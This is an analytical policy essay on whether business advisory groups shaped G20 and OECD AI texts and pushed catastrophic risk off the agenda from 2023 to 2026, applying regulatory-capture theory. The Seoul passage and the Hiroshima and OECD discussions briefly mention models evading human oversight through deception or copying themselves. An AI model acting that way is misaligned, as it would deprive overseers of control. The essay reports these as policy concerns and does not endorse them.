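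Overlap between groups also complicates the B20's strongest claim to have led the G20, which is on employment. The 2013 reviewers thought the B20 had led there, despite its low score, because it kept pressing leaders to help young workers and small firms until they took the issues up. But unions were pressing governments on jobs at the same time, and issued a joint statement with the B20 at the 2011 Cannes summit, so a study of the B20 alone would give it all the credit.

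### A study that could detect influence

A better study would trace where and when each distinctive phrase first appeared across the presidency's opening priorities, working group papers, ministerial declarations, OECD papers and every engagement group's drafts. Business influence would be plausible if a phrase entered the B20's June draft and then appeared in an official draft in August, but if a government paper had already used it in February, the B20 probably copied it. "Risk-based" would be too common a phrase to use for AI, because the European Commission had built its proposed AI law around that idea in 2021.

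Official drafts are the hardest evidence to obtain. Martens wants the G20 to promptly publish all documents from its sherpa, working group and ministerial meetings, which would solve the problem. Otherwise, researchers would have to rely on freedom of information requests, interviews with former officials and leaks like those Haselmann and colleagues used to study the Basel Committee.

The study would also need to record what governments rejected. Requests that only business makes, such as the reporting mechanism for public tenders, are especially useful because their adoption would be hard to explain without business influence, and their rejection shows a limit to that influence. Researchers should also record passages that were removed, such as a warning about AI and biological weapons, and whether the B20 or a government had objected to them first.

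The last step would be to compare similar subjects with and without business advice. The B20 had no integrity task force under India in 2023, but the G20's anti-corruption working group still met. The working group's texts from that year could be compared with those from 2022 and 2024, when the B20 did have one. If the G20 adopted just as much of what business usually asks for in 2023, the task force probably made little difference. The comparison would be rough, because hosts differ in many ways and companies can lobby governments directly. Similarly, in Wannenwetsch's best-scoring year, 2014, Australia's B20 put anti-corruption advice into all of its task forces, which might explain the score, but one host in one year is too little evidence to tell.

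A similar comparison for AI would be between the 2022 G20, which received no B20 recommendation on the subject, and later years. But leaders met in Bali that year two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so governments would have paid more attention to AI in 2023 regardless of what businesses advised.

Researchers could also test for influence easily, without access to secret drafts, by scoring each year's B20 recommendations against the previous year's declaration, which those recommendations cannot have influenced. If the 2024 advice matched the 2023 declaration nearly as often as it matched the 2024 one, most of the match rate would come from things the G20 says every year.

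### What the uptake figures show about AI

The existing figures suggest that G20 texts often share the B20's broad aims, but that governments have refused many of its specific requests, sometimes for years. The B20 has probably had some influence on small practical projects. The only rating on AI also covers two other subjects, and it describes a resemblance between two texts that both favoured innovation and some attention to risk.

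These studies provide no good evidence of whether the B20 put growth at the centre of the G20's AI policy. They are even less informative about catastrophic risk, because the B20's 2025 summary for leaders did not mention it, so a scorer would have had no recommendation to look for. To show that business advice kept catastrophic risk off the agenda, a researcher would need evidence that some government had tried to include it.

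## Catastrophic risk on the official AI agenda from 2023 to 2026

Governments put catastrophic risk into official AI texts in 2023 but have written much less about it since 2025. The table lists the main texts in chronological order, with their wording on risk and the business input on public record. Governments rarely publish who commented on a draft, so a short entry in the last column may only mean that other input was not made public.

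| Date | Text | Wording on risk | Business input on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD AI Principles | No "unreasonable safety risk" | Seats on the expert group |
| October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | Weapons risks and "self-replicating" models | Public survey on the draft principles |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Companies at the summit |
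| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | "severe risks" | Separate commitments by 16 companies |
| February 2025 | Paris statement | Risks to "information integrity" | Companies at the summit |
| August 2025 | UN resolution on a panel and dialogue | "opportunities, risks and impacts" | Consultations with outside groups |
| September 2025 | G20 AI task force statement | "mitigating risks" | Thanks to the B20 |
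| February 2026 | OECD due diligence guidance | "risk-agnostic", with weapons among its examples | Expert group seats and comments from Business at OECD |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit | "Safe and Trusted AI", one of seven themes | Company commitments, and Business at OECD at a ministers' meeting |
| September 2026 | G20 AI Prosperity Objectives | "secure and reliable" | Executives on the guest list |

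### Growth came first

In 2018, the OECD's digital committee convened experts and asked them for principles that would "foster trust in and adoption of AI". In the preamble to the OECD principles, governments wrote of making trustworthiness "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". Under the safety principle, AI systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. This could apply to a faulty recruitment tool or to a system that helps someone build a weapon, and governments did not specify which they meant.

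The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), the unions' counterpart to Business at OECD, welcomed the result because governments had called for a "fair transition" for workers affected by AI (TUAC, *OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence calls for a fair transition*).

Catastrophic risk was never in the OECD's first AI text, so growth did not displace it there. Any explanation has to cover both why the subject joined the official agenda in 2023 and why it later faded.

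### How extreme risk entered the texts

On 24 May 2023, Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. The British government's statement afterwards listed the risks they had discussed, from disinformation to "existential threats". Two weeks later, Britain announced that it would host a summit on AI safety. Sunak also had advisers who worried about extreme risk, so the meeting may have confirmed an existing plan. The meeting is still the best-documented contact between business and a government just before extreme risk reached an intergovernmental agenda, and no business advisory body was involved.

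Some of the G7's wording on catastrophic risk is nearly the same as wording that AI companies had accepted in writing three months earlier. On 21 July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the White House to test whether their systems could "lower barriers to entry for weapons development" and whether models could copy themselves. On 30 October, the G7 published the Hiroshima code of conduct, which used nearly the same phrase about barriers to entry, added nuclear risks, and also covered models that copy themselves. The companies had negotiated the July text with the Biden administration, and outsiders can't tell which side proposed the phrase.

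The European Commission asked the public to comment on a draft of the principles that accompany the code. Business groups could respond, but the survey closed on 20 October, ten days before publication, which left little time for changes.

The Bletchley Declaration followed on 1 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Britain's published guest list for the summit included about forty companies and industry organisations, among them Alibaba, Tencent and the trade association techUK, but neither Business at OECD nor the B20. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading developers that governments should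 help test new models.

Frontier AI companies therefore helped to bring catastrophic risk into official texts, which weakens the claim that business as a whole wanted it kept out. Their role fits better with the suspicion that they preferred to address the risk through voluntary measures, since everything they accepted in 2023 was voluntary.

### Seoul added to both agendas

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a more detailed statement than the one from Bletchley. They described "severe risks" from models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves. China did not join the statement, although a Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, was among the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to define the level at which a risk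 would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

In a separate declaration at the same summit, leaders called for interoperability between national approaches and placed innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. The OECD had made similar changes to its principles earlier that month. Besides the clause on overriding or shutting down harmful systems, governments added language on intentional misuse. They also strengthened the call for interoperable rules because, according to the OECD, so many countries were now writing their own.

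Business at OECD had access to the committee that prepared the OECD revision, and interoperability is one of its main requests, so its advice plausibly had some effect. But the revision also expanded the wording on safety, so governments did not address interoperability at the expense of safety.

### A code becomes a questionnaire

In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento committed to work on a way of showing whether companies followed the Hiroshima code, and asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations applied it. According to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, a page on the British government's website, a G7 working group then oversaw a draft reporting framework with input from outside experts. The OECD tested the framework with developers and launched it in February 2025.

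The result is a questionnaire that companies fill in about themselves. By September 2025, 20 organisations had completed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'* (Hersey, 2025). The OECD found that the answers varied widely, partly because the questions are so open-ended. One company can describe its tests for weapons capability in detail while another offers only general reassurance.

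The finished framework provides less monitoring than was requested, because nobody checks companies' answers. Companies benefit from this, and those in the pilot could presumably complain about questions they disliked. But the G7 had only asked for a way to monitor a voluntary code. Business at OECD published its statement on the framework in April 2025, two months after the launch, so the statement can't have influenced the design. Any advice the body gave during the pilot is not public.

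Hersey also reports that companies often cited EU law as a guide to how they govern AI. This supports Drezner's argument about large markets. The need to comply with EU law in order to sell in Europe may give a company a stronger reason to test its models carefully than a form from the G7 does.

### Paris changed the subject

France hosted the third summit in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. Around 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to information integrity. They did not repeat the warnings about weapons or loss of control.

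France renamed the summit and chose its five themes during 2024, before the American election, so the new American administration can't explain the agenda. The themes were public interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance, and catastrophic risk was at most part of one of them. The change of administration can explain why the United States refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety.

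Britain also declined to sign, and a government spokesperson said the statement did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity and said the next one should not repeat it. So one of the best-connected frontier AI companies wanted more on extreme risk than the governments at the summit agreed to.

French business may have influenced the French government long before the summit. In November 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in resisting binding EU rules on general-purpose models such as those built by the Paris company Mistral. Mistral had been privately lobbying the French government on the issue, and its advisers included a former French digital minister.

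### The G20 task force of 2025

South Africa's G20 task force on AI met in Cape Town on 30 September 2025. Its members spoke of "optimising the benefits of AI, whilst mitigating risks". The G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025) does not mention weapons or loss of control. Of the dangers it covers, it gives the most attention to deepfakes, which officials discussed at a workshop on generative AI. It mentions AI agents once, in an annex on data governance.

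The B20 had recommended a common governance framework, but the task force affirmed that each jurisdiction is entitled to develop, adopt and regulate AI in its own way, while acknowledging a need for cooperation. Interoperability appears only in the annex, where it concerns data and technical standards. Governments shared the B20's general enthusiasm for adoption and skills but did not grant its one specific request on AI.

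The chair thanked the B20 by name, along with the think tank and media groups, for taking up the issues. But the outside organisation documented as contributing to the text's annexes was a think tank, Research ICT Africa, which wrote the paper on data governance priorities with the African Union and a UN office. This is stronger evidence of influence than the chair's thanks, and it suggests that an organisation can have more influence by supplying a paper the host wants than by submitting recommendations through an engagement group.

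The task force also welcomed two 2024 UN General Assembly resolutions on sustainable development and help for poorer countries, one led by the United States and the other by China. Even the Biden administration, which had negotiated the weapons wording with American companies, emphasized development in the General Assembly. A government may raise extreme risk among a few allies but talk about access to AI in a forum where most members have no frontier developer.

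In October 2025, the Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University summarised a review of more than 200 official G20 documents, partly analysed with AI tools. The review found that the G20's treatment of AI changed with each host. Indonesia in 2022 treated AI as an emerging technology that needed good data and skills, India favoured innovation within broad principles, and Brazil emphasised human rights and what poor countries lose by not using AI at all. The summary does not mention extreme risk for any year, including years when the same governments attended AI safety summits.

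### The OECD guidance of 2026

The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) is the most useful case, because business, trade union and civil society bodies all commented on it. It is a voluntary guide to help companies find and deal with the harms that their AI systems, or those of their suppliers and customers, might cause. It covers companies that supply data, computing power or money, companies that build and run AI systems, and companies that use them.

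Work on the OECD's due diligence guidance for responsible AI began before the summits. In November 2022, OECD working parties discussed a paper mapping the relevant companies and issues, and in May 2024 ministers asked for more practical guidance. An expert group of more than 100 people from governments, unions, civil society and companies large and small drafted the ideas behind it. Business at OECD, TUAC and two civil society bodies, OECD Watch and CSISAC, then reviewed the text. Two OECD committees approved it on 26 January 2026, according to the OECD's Korean edition (2026). It came out on 19 February, during the New Delhi summit, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*.

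The most disputed decision is in the first chapter, where the OECD adopts "a risk-agnostic approach to remain evergreen". The OECD explains how a company should look for harms but gives no standard list of them, reasoning that a list would go out of date. The guidance's stated aims include supporting innovation, investment and growth, and promoting interoperability between the many frameworks that companies face.

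#### What the unions and civil society groups objected to

TUAC published *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* on the same day as the guidance. TUAC had supported the project from the start and expected concrete actions on specific risks to workers, with examples. Its general secretary, Veronica Nilsson, wrote that without these the guidance was "little more than a collection of broadly available information". She also objected that the guidance ignored collective bargaining and that workers would be consulted but have no part in deciding how to reduce a risk.

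TUAC goes too far when it says the guidance makes no reference to the risks that AI poses to workers and does not acknowledge that employers use AI to undermine unions. The second chapter has a worked example in which a warehouse company buys a surveillance system and uses it to help identify and dismiss people it believes are organising a union. The OECD concludes that the system's seller contributed to the harm. Another example concerns people who are harmed by labelling disturbing images. TUAC is right that these are illustrations, not recommendations, and that a union could not easily hold a company to them.

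Civil society groups had pressed for two years for a stronger text, according to OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. They were disappointed that the guidance did not set out the range of human rights, environmental and competition harms or address repressive governments' use of AI. OECD Watch still thought it useful because it applies the OECD's full due diligence process to AI, including help for people who have been harmed, which many other frameworks neglect. Linis-Dinco (2026) was harsher, arguing in *Manushya’s Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the OECD treats AI harms as business risks to be managed.

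The critics who published these objections wanted the OECD to name harms to workers, communities and the environment, much like those the G20's think tank and civil society groups had raised. None of the objections is about catastrophic risk.

#### The weapons example that stayed in

The OECD did name some dangers. A box in the second chapter lists examples of high-risk uses from other frameworks, starting with uses that pose chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including the ways in which "barriers to entry can be lowered". This wording comes from the July 2023 company commitments and reached the OECD through the Hiroshima code. It remained after more than two years, a change of government in Washington and a round of comments from Business at OECD.

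The box lists uses of AI, so a system that escapes its developer's control has no obvious place in it, although the Hiroshima code covers models that copy themselves. Elsewhere, the OECD asks developers to consider dangers that arise before release, such as theft of the model and misuse inside the company, and to have plans for shutting systems down safely.

Companies are supposed to rank harms by likelihood and by severity, which depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone. An engineered pandemic would score very high on severity. But each company does its own ranking, and the OECD asks only that the process be credible. Each company also sets its own thresholds for low, medium and high risk. As with the banks' internal ratings, the results depend heavily on how honestly the company assesses its own risks.

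#### What business wanted, and what the final text shows

Neither Business at OECD's comments on the draft guidance nor any draft appears to be public. Its AI paper came out in the same month as the guidance, after the committees had approved the guidance. The nearest statement of its views on this kind of text is *Ten Lessons Learned from 50 Years of Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), which came out in June, four months too late to have influenced the guidance. *Ten Lessons Learned* is evidence of the body's general position and probably resembles what its representatives had been telling the OECD in private.

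In that paper, Business at OECD asks for guidance that is voluntary, flexible and not too prescriptive. It surveyed 47 companies, a small and probably friendly sample, and 95% of respondents gave high priority to reducing duplicate reporting. The AI guidance fits these requests fairly well. It is voluntary, and each of its steps opens with a table matching that step to other frameworks. The first table covers 18 frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, the American government's risk management framework and Singapore's testing tool.

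But the OECD adds that the tables are not an "equivalency framework", so a company that has followed one set of rules can't claim to have met another. Business at OECD's AI paper asked for mutual recognition, which the guidance does not provide. In June, Business at OECD also complained that OECD guidance is often too long and abstract for the staff who have to use it. It asked the OECD to develop future guidance together with business "from the outset", which suggests that business had not been able to write the rules it wanted. Business and the unions both wanted more practical examples.

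The text contains one trace of redrafting. In the foreword, the OECD describes an approach that "enhances the opportunities of AI while addressing risks of adverse impacts". In chapter one, the same sentence has an extra clause, in which the approach also "establishes conditions for AI to be more profitable, innovative and competitive". The surrounding paragraphs are otherwise the same, so somebody either added the growth clause to one version or removed it from the other. Business at OECD would have liked the clause, but so would several governments, and the published text doesn't show who was responsible.

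The OECD's decision to leave a list of risks out of its guidance has at least three possible explanations. Companies may have resisted a list that campaigners could use against them. The American government, which by 2025 objected to much of the usual language on bias and the environment, may have refused to approve one. Or the secretariat may have found that the 38 members could not agree on a list and chosen a method they could all accept. The OECD presents the guidance as internationally agreed and government-backed in *Responsible business conduct and technology*.

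 OECD committees normally decide by consensus, so the United States must at least have let the weapons example stand.

A list of risks could still return through an online tool. The OECD planned to launch the tool in the week of 29 June 2026 and keep updating it through consultation and research, according to AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a page from the Australian office that promotes the OECD's business conduct guidelines. OECD Watch intends to press for the tool to cover the leading risks first. Organisations with enough staff to keep commenting on the tool could have more influence over which harms companies look for than anyone had over the guidance.

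### New Delhi, the UN and the G20 of 2026

India organised its February 2026 summit around seven themes. One was "Safe and Trusted AI", and the others included skills, inclusion and access to computing power. Developers again made voluntary commitments, this time to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These commitments would help India, but unlike those made in Seoul, they could never require a company to hold back a model.

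Ulrik Knudsen met ministers at the GPAI Council a day after the OECD published its guidance and months after India had settled its themes. According to Business at OECD, he also met the Dutch ambassador-at-large, Harry Verweij, to discuss digital policy. Any effect of these meetings would have to appear in later texts.

The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue originated in the Global Digital Compact, which member states agreed in September 2024. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on how to set them up and consulted outside groups. The resulting resolution, of August 2025, covers only non-military AI. It lets the panel decide which risks to assess, so the panel could bring extreme risk back to governments' attention. Governments put safe AI systems on the Dialogue's agenda, along with help for poorer countries and the interoperability of national approaches. In February 2026 the General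 Assembly appointed the panel's members over American objections. The members must disclose conflicts of interest.

The G20 ministers' text of September 2026 focused on prosperity instead, as the G7 had already done. At Kananaskis in June 2025, G7 leaders issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity" that dealt mostly with adoption by governments and small firms. The B7 had met in Ottawa a month earlier, so it could have influenced the statement, but Canada and the United States both wanted a growth agenda anyway.

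### Which causes came first

The change of government in Washington in January 2025 came too late to explain the Paris agenda. It is the best explanation for the text of the 2026 G20, which the United States hosted, and it probably contributed to the G7's new emphasis. It is a weaker explanation for South Africa's G20, which did not address extreme risk even though the United States boycotted its leaders' summit. The administration has not rejected the subject altogether. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 included testing frontier models for national security risks, but in the same plan the administration criticised international AI efforts for burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct.

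Host countries' aims explain the timing of changes in the agenda better than anything else. Britain chose safety, France investment and culture, India and South Africa development, and the United States prosperity, and each text reflected its host's choice. But this explanation can account for almost any text after the fact, and the French government's support for Mistral suggests that some of a host's aims may come from business. Korea is a partial exception because it added innovation and inclusion in Seoul but kept extreme risk on the agenda.

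Rivalry between the United States and China better explains why governments avoid binding rules and inspections than why they stop mentioning a danger. The rivalry was already intense when both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, a year after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi still agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The rivalry sharpened in January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to leading American ones. That may have made ministers less willing to discuss slowing AI development, but France had set the summit's agenda long before.

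Business advice hardly changed over this period, so it can't by itself explain why catastrophic risk rose and fell on the agenda. Business at OECD took part in the OECD's AI work before, during and after the period when catastrophic risk was prominent. Its advice could still have mattered more at some times than at others, as business advice did in Sell's account of TRIPS. Governments that wanted growth in 2025 could draw on many existing business papers about how to achieve it.

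An extreme-risk item that an advisory body openly opposed would be a strong test of business influence, but no clear example is on record because these bodies have mostly ignored the subject. Their public work has concentrated on matters such as jobs. TUAC (2025) reported that Business at OECD and the unions held a joint event on jobs alongside the 2025 OECD ministerial meeting.

### What the unpublished drafts could settle

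No published evidence connects a business advisory body to the disappearance of catastrophic risk as a subject from a summit or G20 text. The dates rule out several possible links, and the companies that had access in 2023 helped to get it included. A link is more plausible in the OECD's work, where Business at OECD had a recognised role throughout. Business at OECD may have influenced the interoperability wording of 2024 and the flexible form of the 2026 guidance, although the OECD kept the weapons example.

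The decisive documents for the guidance are the 2022 mapping paper, the successive drafts and the comments from the four outside bodies. If an early draft listed risks, researchers would need to check whether the list disappeared after business commented or after the American government did. For the Hiroshima framework, they would need the first version of the questionnaire and the notes from the pilot, which might show whether anyone proposed outside checks. For Paris, New Delhi and the 2026 G20, they would need the negotiating drafts, with each government's deletions marked. The OECD and the host governments hold most of these papers, but Business at OECD, TUAC and OECD Watch could each publish the comments they sent on the guidance.

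## How to tell capture from influence

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers, so anyone who alleges it has to show both the harm and its cause. Suppose the missing drafts became public and showed that Business at OECD had asked governments to leave a list of risks out of the AI guidance, and that governments had agreed. That would be influence, but it would be capture only if the decision also left the public worse off.

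### From rules that shut out rivals to rules that are too weak

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. He expected any industry with enough political power to use it to keep out competitors. It would prefer this to a cash subsidy, which attracts newcomers who want a share. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

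Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. According to Wei and colleagues, most commentators on AI governance still mean his version of the idea when they discuss capture.

Scholars now also count the opposite outcome as capture, when an industry gets a rule weakened, repealed or left unenforced. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a collection of mostly American studies, call this "corrosive capture". In one of their examples, two federal banking regulators exempted the banks they supervised from state mortgage laws. In the book's conclusion, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter judge that pressure to shrink regulation is now probably much more common than pressure to expand it. Someone who knows only Stigler's version will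 be suspicious of a licensing scheme for AI models but may see nothing wrong with a text that places no obligations on developers.

### Strong and weak capture

Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public still gains from the rule, and strong if the public would be better off without it. For example, a rule on testing AI models might bring the public a net gain of 6. If companies win exemptions that reduce the gain by 2, the public still gains 4 and the capture is weak. If the exemptions reduce it by 7, the public loses 1 overall and the capture is strong.

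The strength of capture is separate from how much control industry has. Companies could write nearly every line of a rule, and the capture would still be weak if the rule did some good. Moss and Carpenter think most regulators suffer from weak capture at most, and that credible evidence of strong capture is hard to find.

The type of capture affects the remedy. Stigler's followers often recommended abolishing captured rules, which makes sense if the rules exist to keep out competitors. If an industry has weakened a safety rule, abolishing it would remove the protection that remains. Capture is strong when the public would be better off without the rule. A voluntary AI text from the OECD or the G20 places little burden on the public, so it would meet that test only if it did some harm of its own, perhaps by leading a parliament to decide that no law was needed.

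### Capture through information

Companies can also gain control by supplying too much information. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how this works in American rulemaking, mainly on pollution. Agencies must by law consider every comment they receive. Well-funded groups send letters, memoranda and technical reports throughout the process, and poorer groups gradually drop out because they can't afford to read it all. The dominant group then wins whether or not it has the better case.

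Wagner argues that overloading officials with information can lead to capture even if they are determined to resist and nobody is trying to manipulate them. Unintended capture would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires intent by the industry. It may be better to call it a bias in the process, since the companies have only taken part. The OECD and the G20 have no legal duty to weigh every submission, so they can protect themselves from overload more easily than an American agency can. But a small delegation, or a trade union with one AI specialist, still has to read the papers.

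Reliance on industry information doesn't prove capture either. Moss and Carpenter cite a mathematical model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, in which officials who serve the public still favour industry because they need its specialised knowledge. The result can be the best one available if the alternatives are a ban or no rules. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the Carpenter and Moss book, Wallach objects that the model assumes companies fully understand the harm their products do to society. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because developers are often surprised by what their own models can do.

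### Capture through outlook and status

Officials may also come to see the world as an industry does. Kwak (2014) argues in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that people tend to adopt the views of those they regard as members of their own group, those with higher status, and those they know socially. In one experiment he cites, Swiss officers in training trusted people from their own platoon more, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. In another, researchers labelled some participants "stars" after a trivia quiz, effectively at random, and other players offered the stars more money.

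Kwak describes how staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large bank in 2010. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person, who worked for the bank's own regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." An official who has sat beside the same company representatives at OECD meetings for ten years might also come to feel like one of them, without anyone offering a bribe.

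This kind of capture is very hard to prove. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, accepts that regulatory decisions always have several causes. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, goes further and says that capture through ideas begins to resemble the ordinary competition of ideas. Kwak's best reply is that if governments ignore such influence because it is hard to measure, they protect officials only against bribery.

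### A procedure for testing a claim

Stigler thought researchers could infer a rule's purpose from who benefited from it. But every rule benefits somebody, so finding a beneficiary is weak evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss therefore proposed a stricter, three-part standard of proof. A claim about agendas needs a fourth part, because when a subject never reaches the agenda, there is no rule to examine.

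1. **Benchmark.** State what the public interest requires, in terms specific enough for someone to argue that it is wrong.
2. **Shift.** Show that policy moved away from that benchmark and towards what the industry wanted.
3. **Industry action.** Show that the industry meant to cause the move and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.
4. **Dropped issue.** For an agenda, show that someone raised the missing subject and that the forum then dropped it.

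The fact that an industry benefited from a decision is not enough evidence that it acted to bring the decision about. In 1927 the American radio regulator refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and economists later treated this as a classic case of existing stations keeping out rivals. A study in the Carpenter and Moss book found that listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision, and that the broadcasters themselves were divided.

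Governments may also side with industry because voters want them to. Another study in the book examines the agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Elected politicians and much of the public had wanted more drilling, so capture was not the only possible explanation for the agency's conduct, even though some of its staff had taken gifts and bribes. An American administration that campaigned on growth and then wrote growth into a G20 text could likewise argue that it was doing what voters wanted.

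The requirement about dropped issues addresses an old complaint about research on hidden power. Bachrach and Baratz later developed their argument into the idea of a "nondecision", which they defined as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision maker's interests (quoted in *Bias In Agenda-Setting*). Debnam objected in *Nondecisions and Power* that they had not made the concept into a useful analytic tool. Looking for someone who raised the subject gives the researcher an event to investigate, but it will miss some real cases, including Crenson's account of Gary, where people kept quiet about air pollution because they expected U.S. Steel to object.

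Wallach calls the whole standard "exceptionally demanding" and notes that Carpenter and Moss admit some doubt that even the Civil Aeronautics Board, their closest match, meets it. Carpenter and Moss accept that the standard may miss some capture, but think false accusations are now the more common mistake. They also require the shift to be consistent or repeated, so a single summit that leaves out a subject would not be enough.

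### Three cases

The table applies the procedure to the two precedents and to AI. It treats a forum's choice of subjects as a kind of policy, which stretches a definition that Carpenter and Moss wrote for regulation.

| | Intellectual property in trade | Internal ratings in Basel II | Catastrophic risk in AI forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | **Arguable.** Poor countries should be able to afford essential medicines, though drug companies reply that patents pay for research. | **Arguable.** Banks should hold enough capital to survive their own losses, though higher capital may make loans dearer. | **Deeply disputed.** Forums should act on the severe dangers that governments named in 2023, though many people consider those dangers remote. |
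| Shift | **Shown.** Governments lost the freedom to refuse patents on drugs, although they kept compulsory licences. | **Shown.** The committee's own study expected required capital to fall by up to 26.7% for banks on the advanced method. | **Partly shown.** The Paris statement left out the warnings from Bletchley and Seoul, but the OECD kept a weapons example in its 2026 guidance. |
| Industry action | **Shown.** American companies recruited European and Japanese business federations and wrote a detailed proposal with them. | **Probable.** The big banks' association asked for internal ratings and helped to develop them, but many supervisors also wanted weights that followed risk. | **Not shown.** No public document links a business advisory body to an omission, and frontier AI companies helped to put the subject on the agenda. |
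| Dropped issue | **Shown.** Developing countries had sought looser patent rules at the UN agency, and the trade talks produced stricter ones. | **Partly shown.** Small banks and developing countries raised objections to the draft, and the committee heard them but changed little. | **Partly shown.** Governments raised the subject at Bletchley and France gave it little room in Paris, but no record shows anyone proposing it to the G20. |
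| Verdict | **Probable capture of the agenda.** Companies largely settled which questions negotiators faced, while governments kept important exceptions. | **Probable weak capture.** The rules still did some good, and the committee later limited the banks' models. | **Capture not shown.** The subject faded from several forums, but the evidence points to host governments more than to business. |

In both precedents, later corrections support the benchmark. Governments adopted the Doha Declaration on medicines, and regulators set a floor under the results of banks' models. These corrections don't prove that the original decisions were capture, since people learn from experience, but they show that the benchmark wasn't only the critics' opinion. No AI forum has yet corrected itself in this way.

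Even the highest estimate of the danger would not change the verdict on AI much, because it would not add evidence that business caused the omission, which is where the case for capture is weakest. The lack of evidence does not disprove capture, since the drafts and comments that could show industry action are mostly private.

### Why the benchmark is hardest for AI

Even with all the drafts, a researcher would still have to judge what the forums should have done to identify capture. A 2021 article in ProMarket, the online magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argues that nobody can separate capture from sincere ideology without a generally accepted view of the public interest, and doubts that readers will find one. For example, a regulator who sides with tobacco companies might sincerely believe in smokers' freedom to choose.

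People who disagree about AI often disagree about probabilities. Suppose a safety rule costs 0.1% of the world's economic output every year and halves the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe that would destroy 20% of a year's output. If the yearly chance is 1%, the rule cuts it by half a percentage point, and the benefit is 0.5% of 20%, or 0.1% of output, which equals the cost. Someone who puts the chance at 5% would find the benefit five times the cost, while someone who puts it at 0.1% would find it only a tenth of the cost.

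If a forum rejects the rule after business has lobbied against it, two people who agree on every fact about the lobbying could still disagree about whether it was capture. The one who believes the 5% figure has grounds to suspect capture, while the one who believes the 0.1% figure sees companies helping governments avoid a mistake.

They may also value growth differently. If AI speeds up medical research, a rule that slows AI down could lead to deaths as well as lost money, and its cost would be far above 0.1% of output. Someone who fears human extinction would put the loss far above 20%, and would think the rule worth having at a much lower probability.

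Later events would not settle whether a decision was the result of capture. Kwak argues, writing about banking, that a bad outcome doesn't prove a policy was bad, because the policy may have been a reasonable bet that went wrong. Neither an AI disaster in 2030 nor ten quiet years would prove whether the G20's silence in 2025 was capture or a wise choice. A fair benchmark has to rest on what people could have known when they made the decision.

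Governments' own commitments may offer a better starting point. Carpenter, also writing in ProMarket, suggests treating the laws a legislature has passed as a statement of the public interest, and asking whether an agency has moved away from them towards industry's interests. AI forums have no such laws, but the texts their members have agreed could be used in a similar way. Governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, so an observer can ask why a later text by the same governments omits the danger, without first estimating its probability. This test is limited because membership differs from forum to forum and governments may change their minds for good reasons.

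The disagreement also matters less when a measure costs little. If the invented rule cost only 0.005% of output, even the person who believes in 0.1% would want it, because the benefit would be 0.01%. A common format for reporting dangerous AI incidents might cost that little. If business persuaded a forum to drop such a measure, people with very different views of AI could agree that the public had lost.

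### Who gains from an accusation of capture

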